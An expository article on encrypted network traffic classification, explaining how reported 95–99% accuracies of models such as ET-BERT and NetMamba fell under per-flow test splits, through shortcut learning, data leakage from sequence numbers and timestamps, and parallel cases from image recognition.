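# Encrypted traffic classification as a case of shortcut learning and benchmark overclaiming

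## What encrypted traffic classifiers do and what they were reported to achieve

Encrypted traffic classification means identifying which application, website or malicious program produced a piece of network traffic without decrypting it. Network operators and security teams want this because encryption has disabled many of their older tools. Between 2017 and 2024 researchers published a series of machine-learning classifiers with reported scores of 95 to 99%, but the scores fell sharply in re-tests in 2025 and 2026. The original scores were odd even before the re-tests, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what traffic consists of, what encryption hides and how researchers score a classifier.

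### What an observer can still see

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, units of at most about 1,500 bytes on most networks. A packet consists of headers, which hold addresses and control fields, and usually a payload, which holds the content. The headers come in layers, which *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes in its survey of the field. The Ethernet header carries the hardware addresses of devices on the local network. The IP header carries the IP addresses used to route the packet between networks. The transport header, most often that of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), carries port numbers, which identify the sending and receiving programs, and fields for ordering packets and recovering lost ones. A flow is all the packets that travel in either direction between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol.

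When a laptop opens a web page over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, the laptop and the server first set up a TCP connection with three short packets. During this exchange, each side picks a random starting value for its sequence number, a 32-bit counter that rises with every byte it sends. The other side confirms what has arrived by sending back an acknowledgment number on the same scale. Many machines also put a timestamp in each TCP header to help measure network delay.

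The next packet usually carries the Client Hello, the first TLS message. It lists the encryption methods the laptop supports and normally names the website in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server chooses a method in its reply, the Server Hello, and the two sides derive a shared key. Under TLS 1.3, the current version, they encrypt almost everything from that point on, including the server's certificate, which older versions sent unencrypted. The request for the page and the page itself follow as encrypted payload.

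Someone who records this connection in transit cannot read the page, but they can see both IP addresses, both ports, the sequence and acknowledgment numbers, and the timestamps. They can also measure the size, direction and arrival time of every packet. They can see the server name too, unless both sides use Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension that hides it.

### Why operators want to classify traffic

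An internet provider that can tell video calls from file downloads can give the calls priority on a crowded link. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also list network management, security and lawful interception among the uses of traffic classification. For security teams, the main use is detecting malware. An infected machine often has to contact whoever controls it, and it can do so over TLS like any other program, so the defender has to recognise the connection without reading its contents.

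Older classifiers could often identify an application by its port number, but many applications now share the same ports. Another older method, deep packet inspection, searches payloads for telltale strings, which encryption hides. *netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of web traffic under TLS at over 95% and concludes that a model for production networks has to learn from headers, timing and flow behaviour.

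An early draft of *netFound* describes the two tasks that recur in this literature. In application identification, the model assigns traffic to classes that each represent one application. In intrusion detection, the model either separates benign from malicious traffic or identifies the type of attack.

### What a ciphertext should give away

A modern cipher has to do more than make a message unreadable, and cryptographers define the requirement as a game. An adversary submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one, picked at random, and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure in this sense if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess right with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

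If a classifier could tell Gmail payloads from Skype payloads of the same length by their encrypted bytes alone, an adversary could use it to win the game by submitting one message of each kind and running the classifier on the resulting ciphertext. Such a classifier would amount to a break of the cipher, which would be a far more significant result than an improvement in traffic analysis.

TLS 1.3 permits only ciphers that cryptographers believe meet this standard, mainly AES in GCM mode and ChaCha20-Poly1305. It also gives every encrypted record a fresh initial value, so the same plaintext produces a different ciphertext each time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues conclude from this that a model can learn only the length from a TLS 1.3 ciphertext.

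Packet length can reveal a good deal, however, especially over a whole flow. A voice call produces small packets at a steady pace, while a film arrives in large bursts. A web page loads as a particular set of text, scripts and images, each with its own size. *ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) includes as a baseline FS-Net, an earlier neural network whose only input is the sequence of packet sizes in a flow. On a task with 120 websites, where random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, FS-Net was right 86% of the time. On 196 iPhone applications, it was right only 37% of the time. Sizes therefore help, though how much depends heavily on the task, and a classifier that beats chance on encrypted traffic is no cause for suspicion. A near-perfect score does need an explanation when the model has little besides ciphertext to work with.

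### How researchers train and score a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, where the label might be the name of the application that produced the traffic. Researchers divide their labelled recordings into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. Lin and colleagues split theirs 8:1:1. The test score estimates how well the model would perform on future traffic, but the estimate is good only if the test examples are as new to the model as that traffic would be.

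Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. It can flatter a model when some classes are rare, so many papers also report an F1 score. For a given class, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall R is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a test set holds 95 ordinary flows and 5 malware flows, a model that labels every flow ordinary has an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 on the ordinary class and 0 on malware, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

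Most of the models discussed here also go through pre-training, a method borrowed from language and image processing. Because labelled traffic is scarce and unlabelled traffic is plentiful, the model is first trained on unlabelled traffic, typically to reconstruct hidden parts of the input. Researchers then keep the encoder, the component that turns a packet or a flow into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers meant to summarise it. They add a small classifier on top and train on labelled data.

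In that last stage, researchers can use the labelled data to train the whole model, encoder included, which is called fine-tuning. Or they can use a frozen encoder, keeping its weights fixed and training only the small classifier, which shows how much useful information the embeddings already held. According to *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, a critical review of the field by Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in all the earlier papers researchers trained the encoder along with the classifier.

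Zhao, Dettori and colleagues also question whether this kind of pre-training suits encrypted data. A model can fill in a missing word because the words of a sentence depend on one another, and the patches of a photograph are similarly related. If the encryption is sound, the bytes of a ciphertext do not depend on one another in any way that a model could exploit, so it learns nothing from trying to fill in missing bytes.

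### The datasets and the reported scores

Three public collections of traffic recur throughout.

- **ISCX-VPN** dates from 2016 and covers services such as web browsing, voice calls, streaming, chat and email. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded them both with and without a virtual private network (VPN), which wraps a user's traffic in an encrypted tunnel to an intermediate server. Researchers use it to detect VPN use, to identify the service or to identify the application.
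- **USTC-TFC** has ten classes of normal traffic and ten of malware, collected from 2011 to 2015 according to TIB's *ustc tfc*, a library catalogue entry.
- **CSTNET-TLS1.3** contains visits to 120 websites that support TLS 1.3. Lin and colleagues recorded it between March and July 2021 and used the SNI field to label the flows.

In 2017, Wei Wang and colleagues applied a one-dimensional convolutional neural network (1D-CNN), which slides small filters along its input, to the raw bytes of the ISCX-VPN dataset. Earlier classifiers had mostly used statistics that experts chose in advance, such as average packet size, whereas the 1D-CNN learned its own features from the first 784 bytes of a connection. Lotfollahi and Jafari (2017) presented Deep Packet, which classifies single packets, and reported an average recall of 0.98 for applications and 0.94 for types of traffic on the same dataset.

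ET-BERT, named after the language model BERT, brought pre-training to wide attention in this field. It treats traffic as text in which each pair of bytes is a word. Lin and colleagues pre-trained it on about 30 gigabytes of unlabelled traffic to reconstruct hidden byte pairs and to judge whether two fragments came from the same burst, a run of consecutive packets in one direction. The fine-tuned model reached a macro F1 of 98.9% on the services in ISCX-VPN and 97.4% on CSTNET-TLS1.3, where it beat the best earlier method by ten points. Pre-training seemed to be responsible for much of this, since leaving it out of a smaller experiment on the ISCX-VPN applications lowered F1 from 94% to 56%.

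Lin and colleagues report that they removed the Ethernet header, the IP header and the TCP ports when preparing data for ET-BERT. This leaves the rest of the TCP header in place, although later papers often describe ET-BERT as a model of payloads alone.

YaTC, introduced by Zhao, Zhan and colleagues in *Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (2023), treats a flow as an image. It takes 80 bytes of header and 240 bytes of payload from each of five packets and arranges them in a grid of 40 by 40 bytes, with the ports set to zero and the IP addresses randomised. In pre-training, the model had to reconstruct the grid from a tenth of its contents. NetMamba, introduced by Wang, Xie and colleagues in *NetMamba* (2024), uses the same number of bytes but arranges them in a single sequence. It replaces the Transformer, the architecture behind ET-BERT and YaTC, with Mamba, a newer design whose computation grows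 more slowly with the length of the input. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported accuracy between 91% and 99.9% on six datasets, at up to 60 times the speed of earlier models.

| Model | Reported by | Measure | ISCX-VPN | USTC-TFC | CSTNET-TLS1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Packet | Lotfollahi and Jafari | recall | 98% (applications) | – | – |
| ET-BERT, single packets | Lin and colleagues | macro F1 | 98.9% (services), 99.4% (applications) | 99.2% | 97.4% |
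| YaTC | Zhao, Zhan and colleagues | accuracy | 98.1% | 97.9% | – |
| NetMamba | Wang and colleagues | accuracy | 98.1% | 99.6% | – |

Two further models were reported mainly as improvements on these. *TrafficFormer* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues) added a harder pre-training task about the order and direction of packets, and reported F1 gains of up to 10% across six datasets. The early draft of netFound reported an F1 score 9% higher than existing models on traffic from a university campus. netFound takes different input from the others. It splits headers at field boundaries, adds timing and direction, and at first included only a few bytes of payload, which a later revision dropped. Work on such models has continued since the re-tests, and *NetMamba+* (2026) includes a system for classifying live traffic.

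The figures in the table cannot be used to rank the classifiers. ET-BERT's accuracy on ISCX-VPN was 87.7% in Zhao, Zhan and colleagues' comparison and 95.7% in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On recordings of Tor, an anonymity network, it was 65.4% and 99.7%, respectively. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues point out that each group filtered and regrouped the public recordings in its own way, often leaving a different number of classes, which may account for part of the differences.

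### Why the scores were surprising

Lin and colleagues saw that high scores on encrypted payloads needed an explanation. They proposed that real ciphers are imperfectly random and that ET-BERT picks up the patterns that remain. To support this, they ran 15 statistical tests on the output of five ciphers. Each test yields a p-value, and they took a value of 1 to mean perfect randomness. Because the values were below 1, they concluded that none of the five ciphers is perfectly random.

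This misreads the tests. A p-value is the probability that a truly random sequence would look at least as irregular as the one under test. Random data therefore produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only values close to 0 count as evidence against randomness. Of the 75 values that Lin and colleagues report, one is below 0.01, the customary threshold. This is about what good ciphers would produce, since random data would put an average of 0.75 values below that threshold.

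Their other argument is that ET-BERT scored highest on collections that include old ciphers such as RC4 and 3DES. RC4 has known statistical flaws, and Lin and colleagues note that some of the malware traffic in USTC-TFC is not encrypted at all. Neither point explains why ET-BERT still scored above 97% on CSTNET-TLS1.3, where Wickramasinghe and colleagues found only modern ciphers. Not everyone in the field accepted the premise. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues wrote that a thorough understanding of encrypted payload content is impossible, though they still filled three quarters of YaTC's input with payload bytes.

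Packet sizes and timing do not explain ET-BERT's accuracy either, because it did best when it had the least of both. Lin and colleagues built one version that classifies a single packet, which has only one size, and another that classifies five consecutive packets from a flow, which provide a sequence of sizes. On the ISCX-VPN applications, the single-packet version reached an F1 of 99.4% and the five-packet version 73.1%. On Tor traffic, the figures were 99.2% and 58.9%. The single-packet version had more training examples, up to 5,000 per class against 500, but that cannot fully explain its lead. When Lin and colleagues limited both versions to 100 examples per class on the VPN applications, the single-packet version still led by 94% to 74%.

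On the CSTNET-TLS1.3 dataset, ET-BERT identified which of 120 websites each packet belonged to 97.4% of the time. Its input was that one packet, with the IP addresses and ports removed and a payload that should be indistinguishable from noise.

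## What makes a predictive feature a shortcut

If the encryption is sound, ET-BERT's predictions must have depended on information from something other than the encrypted bytes. This is a fault only if that information is of the wrong kind, in which case machine-learning researchers call a rule based on it a shortcut. They developed the idea mainly on photographs, where it is easier to see what a model has relied on.

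### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to a label. They sort these rules into four classes, each contained in the one before:

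1. all possible rules, including useless ones;
2. rules that give the right answers on the training data, including those that merely memorise it;
3. rules that also give the right answers on test data collected in the same way as the training data;
4. the intended solution, which still works when the data change in ways that should not matter.

A shortcut belongs to class 3 but not to class 4.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could pass an ordinary test on such pictures by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. This network learned to use position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance.

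An ordinary test could not have revealed this, because the training and test pictures usually come from one collection and share any regularity that arose during collection. The network also could not have learned from the training pictures that shape was the right basis, because all three rules fit them equally well. The preference for shape comes from the people who set the task, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

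They give several reasons why networks so often learn shortcuts. Under the usual training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple rule that works, and the usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. The architecture matters too, since a convolutional network could not have relied on position because it slides the same filters across the input. More data seldom helps, because a larger collection usually contains the same regularities.

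### Shortcuts in photographs

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can label many of these photographs correctly by detecting grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service a photograph of cows on a beach. The service's top labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

Beery and colleagues measured the effect of background with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so photograph every animal against the same background. A classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras had an error rate of 19% on other days at the same cameras and 41% at nine new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Removing most of the background halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the background cannot fully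 explain the difference.

Texture is the best-known example of a shortcut, though researchers now dispute it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 1,280 test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Training the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its figure to 81%, so the texture bias came largely from the training data.

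Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the 2018 pictures had texture all over the background as well as on the object, which made it a stronger signal. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. When they cut each picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the 2018 pictures contained. The texture shortcut may therefore be partly an artefact of how it was tested.

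*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a popular benchmark had a source tag, and one classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

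Newer vision models also rely on shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about pictures in which a cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, suggests a wrong answer. They tested 15 models that process both images and text, which scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing, but between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The scores were low partly because Yang and colleagues took all the questions from the errors of one of these models, GPT-4o. Still, *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) also concludes that scale alone does not remove shortcuts. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), conventionally trained networks relied on hair colour and background more than networks trained with language guidance did.

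### Related terms

The term "spurious correlation" often appears alongside "shortcut" and refers to a property of a dataset. In one image dataset, for example, a source tag appears mainly on photographs of horses. A traffic dataset could contain a similar correlation if researchers recorded each application in a separate session, because the TCP timestamps would then fall in a different range for each application.

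A shortcut is the rule a model follows when it relies on such a correlation. It is a property of the model, because a dataset can contain the correlation without every model using it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network trained on the same horse photographs. It scored well too, but it relied on the horse and rider. Similarly, a traffic dataset may contain timestamps that reveal the application, but only a classifier that relies on them has taken the shortcut.

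Data leakage is a fault in the experiment that lets the model learn from information it would not have in real use. Wildlife cameras take bursts of up to five frames about a second apart, so randomly splitting single frames would put near-copies of some test pictures into the training set. Beery and colleagues made sure that no burst appeared in both their training and validation sets. Putting packets from one flow into both training and test data is the same mistake with traffic.

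D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equal test scores that behave differently in use. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The models' accuracy on the test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

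*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable example in traffic sent through Surfshark, a VPN service. NetMamba and a simple decision tree were both about 96% to 97% accurate. Blanking the TCP sequence and acknowledgment numbers reduced NetMamba's accuracy to 86% and the tree's only to 95%. As in the work of D'Amour and colleagues, the difference was not visible in the original test scores, although they kept the model the same and this comparison used two different kinds.

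D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which a model must use the spurious feature to get the best benchmark score, so every well-trained copy will have the same defect.

### A worked example

Suppose that a benchmark contains equal numbers of malware flows and ordinary flows, and that each flow has two features, each of which points to one class or the other. One feature is an artefact of the recording. It agrees with the true label 95% of the time in the benchmark and 50% of the time elsewhere, which is no better than a coin toss. The other is a real signal that agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. If the two features make their errors independently, 400 flows will divide on average as follows:

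| Which feature points to the true label | Benchmark | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 285 | 150 |
| Only the artefact | 95 | 50 |
| Only the real signal | 15 | 150 |
| Neither | 5 | 50 |

On the benchmark, a model that follows the artefact classifies 380 of the 400 flows correctly (95%), while a model that follows the real signal classifies 300 correctly (75%). Combining the two features does not improve on the artefact alone, because the artefact gives the right label for 95 of the 110 flows on which they disagree. Training therefore favours the artefact. A researcher who chose between the models by test score would also pick the one that follows the artefact, even with a larger benchmark of the same kind.

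Outside the benchmark, the model that follows the artefact gets 200 of the 400 flows right, or 50%, while the model that follows the real signal still gets 300 right. The first model's confidence would barely reflect its drop in accuracy. If it has learned how reliable each feature is in the benchmark, it assigns its answer a probability of 98% when the features agree and 86% when they disagree. Its average confidence is 95% on the benchmark, which matches its accuracy there, and falls only to 92% elsewhere, where it is right half the time.

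D'Amour and colleagues would call this a structural failure. If the real signal were also 95% reliable, a model could learn either feature and get the same score, and the problem would be underspecification.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on real photographs. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, which leave traces that people can hardly see. They then varied how often they compressed a training picture with its class's setting instead of a random one. As this link grew stronger, the model became more accurate on test pictures compressed according to the same scheme and less accurate on the original test pictures, although weak links had no noticeable effect on the originals. They also found a natural link between compression and class in ImageNet itself, but it was weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0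 to 1.

### How the intended use decides what counts as a shortcut

In the worked example, the artefact is a shortcut because it stops working outside the benchmark. On a network where it agreed with the label 90% of the time, it would be the better feature to use. In traffic classification, earlier researchers listed suspect header fields and removed them from every dataset. Wang and colleagues, all of whom also worked on NetMamba, argue that researchers should instead decide case by case, because a field can be a shortcut in one setting and useful evidence in another.

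Their tool, BiasSeeker, helps with the decision by ranking header fields according to how much each reveals about the label. For a field X and labels Y, it calculates the adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and E[I] is the reduction expected by chance. H(X) and H(Y) are the total uncertainty about the field and the label. The result is about 0 for a field that is no more informative than chance and 1 for a field that matches the labels perfectly. A real signal would also score highly, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked fields are shortcuts.

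Wang and colleagues applied the tool to 19 public datasets and sorted the suspicious fields into three groups:

- IP addresses, ports and the server name, which researchers often use to label the data in the first place. Wang and colleagues call these "data-leakage identifiers", a broader use of "leakage" than the one above.
- Sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps, whose absolute values are specific to a machine or connection.
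- Fields with little connection to the application. These include checksums, the time to live, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, and the TCP window size, which states how much data a machine is ready to receive.

Whether a predictive feature is a shortcut depends on the setting. A server's IP address is good evidence of the service as long as the service keeps that address. Wang and colleagues accept that such fields can be useful on a controlled industrial network whose layout does not change. On the open internet, many websites can share an address, and services move from one address to another. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists rare IP addresses and uncommon ports among the shortcuts in intrusion detection, because models that rely on them flag harmless new traffic as malicious.

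The server name may be a valid way to identify an application, according to Wang and colleagues, but it is fragile evidence of malware because malware writers try to evade detection. In CSTNET-TLS1.3, Lin and colleagues used the server name to label the flows, so a model that uses the name is copying the label. Such a model might do just as well on any network where the name is visible, but so would a simple lookup, and its score would not be evidence that it could classify traffic when the name is hidden.

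The absolute value of a TCP timestamp comes from the sending machine's clock, which has nothing to do with the application, but the difference between two timestamps shows how much time passed between packets, which does depend on the application. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest converting timestamps to differences.

Packet length seems the safest of the four. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that delayed and lost packets. They measured how far each field's distribution shifted using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was about 0.05 for packet length and 2.36 for TCP window size, so a classifier that relied on window size could easily fail on another network. However, this comparison covers only changes in connection quality. Application updates and padding can also change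 packet lengths, and Wang and colleagues count length-based rules among those likely to become obsolete.

Wang and colleagues' accuracy tests are weaker evidence. They blanked or altered fields in six datasets, and the effect on accuracy varied. Blanking the IP addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy by five points on ISCX-VPN and by less than two on CSTNET-TLS1.3. Blanking the sequence and acknowledgment numbers lowered it by ten points on the Surfshark traffic but slightly raised it on USTC-TFC. This fits the claim that a field's importance depends on the dataset. But they tested each model only on flows from the dataset they had trained it on, so the results don't establish which fields would fail on a different network. They also write that removing addresses or server names consistently lowered accuracy, but in their figures, blanking the server name raised NetMamba's accuracy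 on three of the six datasets.

The ranking can also miss shortcuts, because it considers one field at a time and two fields may reveal the label only in combination. Wang and colleagues concluded from it that sequence numbers are not a strong shortcut in VPN traffic, but the ten-point loss on Surfshark occurred in VPN traffic. NetMamba lost about as much when they kept the differences between sequence numbers and randomised only the starting values. This is odd, because the starting values should already have been random, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it.

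In image recognition, too, a feature that is a shortcut in one task can be useful in another. Compression traces mislead object classifiers but help detect AI-generated pictures, and Stojnić and colleagues found that the models most sensitive to these traces were better at detecting such pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on satellite images rely more on texture than models trained on everyday photographs, and texture may well be the right basis for telling forest from farmland. *TopoPerception* (2025) treats shape as the potential shortcut when a test is meant to measure recognition by texture.

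### The objection that any feature that works is legitimate

A network operator might say that it does not matter how a classifier produces its labels, as long as they are right. Context is often useful, since most cows do stand on grass and an umbrella usually does mean rain. Training a model to avoid shortcuts can also reduce its performance on ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues trained one model to resist misleading cues, which raised its accuracy on questions with cues it had not seen before from 35% to 78% but lowered its performance on ordinary questions by 14%.

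The objection is sound when the classifier will run under the conditions of the benchmark, or close to them. In the worked example, the artefact would be the better choice for any operator if more than five-ninths of their traffic resembled the benchmark. But a test on a random part of one recording shows only that a feature works within that recording. An operator who wants to rely on server addresses needs separate evidence that the addresses on their own network will stay the same.

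The reason a classifier succeeds also affects what researchers can conclude. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a score on a dataset from the ability the dataset is meant to measure, and note that a lookup table could reproduce the dataset's labels. A classifier that recognises websites by their server addresses may be useful, but its success is not evidence that a model can learn from encrypted payloads, and a list of addresses would do the same job with less computation.

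Some features would be illegitimate in any deployment. For example, a TCP connection's initial sequence number is random, so a classifier cannot use it to identify the application that opened a new connection. The number helps only if the classifier has already seen labelled packets from the same connection, and an operator with those labels would not need to classify the remaining packets.

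## Data leakage from splitting flows between training and test data

Packet benchmarks often contain labelled training packets from the same flows as the test packets. This happens because researchers usually pool the packets of each class and assign each packet at random to the training, validation or test set, which is called a per-packet split. In a per-flow split, they assign whole flows instead. According to Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, all earlier work on classifying single packets used a per-packet split.

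### How a per-packet split leaks the label

Suppose a laptop visits one of the 120 websites in CSTNET-TLS1.3. The server happens to start its sequence numbers at 3,000,000,000, the laptop starts at 1,200,000,000, and the server sends a page of one million bytes. The label then leaks in four steps:

1. Every packet of the visit receives the website's name as its label.
2. The researchers shuffle all the packets in the dataset and put 80% of them in the training set, including about 80% of the packets from this visit.
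3. The server's packets in the training set have sequence numbers between 3,000,000,000 and 3,001,000,000 and acknowledgment numbers just above 1,200,000,000. The model learns to associate these values with the website.
4. A test packet from the same visit has values in the same narrow ranges, so the model gives it the same label, which is correct.

The page takes up only about 0.02% of the 4.3 billion possible sequence numbers, so few other flows will fall in the same range, and even fewer will also match on the acknowledgment number. Zhao and colleagues call the two numbers together an implicit flow identifier, which places each flow at random in a space of about 64 bits. TCP timestamps also help identify a flow, because packets sent close together in time have similar values.

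A model that reads raw bytes in pairs, as ET-BERT does, can easily learn this pattern. Over the whole visit, the first two bytes of the server's sequence number take only 16 of 65,536 possible values, and the first two bytes of its acknowledgment number don't change. These values don't help the model on the next visit, because both machines pick new starting values.

The leak affects nearly every test packet unless flows are very short. In an 8:1:1 split, each packet has a 0.2 chance of being left out of the training set. If a test packet comes from a flow of n packets, the chance that none of the others is in the training set is 0.2^(n − 1).

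| Packets from the flow in the dataset | Chance of no match in training | Average number of matches in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 million | 7.2 |

Here n counts only the packets that remain after any sampling. If researchers kept one packet from each flow, no flow could be split between training and test data, and the two kinds of split should give the same score. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shortcut in Generalization* by varying how many packets they kept from each flow. With one packet per flow, the difference in accuracy between the splits was close to zero. The difference grew as they kept more packets, reaching 17.8 points on ISCX-VPN and 4.3 points on USTC-TFC when they kept them all.

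Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on one header field at a time. On ISCX-VPN, a classifier given only the acknowledgment number scored 28 points lower in macro F1 under a per-flow split than under a per-packet split, and one given only the sequence number scored 22 points lower. Yet removing either field from a classifier that had all the fields lowered its score by at most 0.2 points. Ports and other fields probably identify the flow just as well, so deleting a few suspicious fields is an unreliable remedy.

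Researchers in intrusion detection had described the leak earlier. In *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) used a dataset that contains separate recordings of the same attacks on household devices. They trained a decision tree to separate attack packets from ordinary ones using one identifying field at a time. Most fields worked better when the researchers mixed two recordings and split the packets at random than when they trained on one recording and tested on the other. The exceptions included the destination port, which worked in both set-ups for two of the attacks because their traffic was so uniform that one simple rule was enough.

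### Accuracy when flows stay whole

Zhao and colleagues re-tested five published models and tested their own, Pcap-Encoder, which they designed to read packet headers and ignore payloads. The six tasks used the three public datasets: VPN use, service (six classes) and application (16 classes) on ISCX-VPN; malware and program on USTC-TFC; and website on CSTNET-TLS1.3.

They first removed packets unrelated to the labels, such as network management traffic, which made up about 5% of ISCX-VPN and 10% of USTC-TFC. Then they split the flows 7:1 between training and testing and used the same split for every model. In the training data, they reduced each class to the size of the smallest, which left 98,640 packets for the website task, or 822 per website. They kept the natural class proportions in the test data. For comparison, they also made an 8:1:1 per-packet split like the one Lin and colleagues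 used for ET-BERT.

Some tasks were too easy to be informative. Every model separated malware from normal traffic with at least 97% accuracy under the per-flow split, even with a frozen encoder. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the two splits only on the 16 applications and the 120 websites. The table gives the accuracy of fully trained models on the websites. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models classified whole flows instead of single packets.

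| Model | Single packets, per-packet split | Single packets, per-flow split | Whole flows, per-flow split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 55.3% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 77.3% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 78.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 71.4% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 90.8% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | – |

The per-packet split also gave a misleading ranking. YaTC and ET-BERT were among the top three under that split but came last when flows were kept whole. Pcap-Encoder lost the least, partly because its input includes the IP addresses, which the other models' designers had removed or scrambled. The losses were smaller on the 16 applications, where ET-BERT fell from 96.8% to 82.8% and YaTC from 98.5% to 79.1%. The five published models lost between 14 and 23 points on this task, consistent with the 17.8 points Yu and colleagues measured on the same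 dataset.

Even 28% is far better than guessing, so a single packet from one of these websites contains some usable information, though much less than the original scores suggested.

### How much of the fall comes from leakage

The two splits differ in more than leakage. Zhao and colleagues balanced the training classes in the per-flow split but describe no such step for the per-packet split, which probably also gave the models more training packets. Either difference could lower the per-flow scores, and there is some evidence that they matter. On whole flows, ET-BERT's macro F1 was 51.5% with balanced training, and it rose by an unreported amount when Zhao and colleagues restored the original class proportions while keeping the per-flow split.

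Another of their experiments helps separate the causes. They kept the per-packet split but removed the sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps from both training and test data, and ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%. Balancing cannot explain this loss of 45 points, because the split was the same. The other 24 points, from 52.2% to 28.0%, may come from leakage through other fields, from the smaller and balanced training set, or from both.

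YaTC and NetMamba were also at a disadvantage when classifying single packets. Both take five packets from a flow as input, so Zhao and colleagues had to copy each packet five times to fill it. The two models' low scores on the per-flow split are therefore a poor measure of their ability, although both reached 97% to 98% with the same copied input when packets from the same flow appeared in both training and test data.

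Whole flows are a fairer test for most of these models, and the results are much better. netFound identified the website 90.8% of the time when no flow appeared in both the training and test data. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) split this dataset the same way and found similar accuracy for three of the older models: 62.6% for ET-BERT, 74.5% for YaTC and 79.4% for NetMamba. Their own model, AlignTraffic, reached 90.4%, but it depended heavily on the first packet they kept from each flow, which can contain an unencrypted Server Hello. Under a per-flow split, models can therefore recognise websites in TLS 1.3 traffic with high accuracy from whole flows, at least in this dataset, but not near-perfectly from a single packet.

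Leakage between packets cannot explain every high score. Zhao and colleagues list the original evaluations of NetMamba and netFound as using per-flow splits, and could not determine which kind of split YaTC used. When each example is a whole flow, its packets cannot be divided between the training and test data, so NetMamba's reported 98.1% on ISCX-VPN must have another explanation, legitimate or not.

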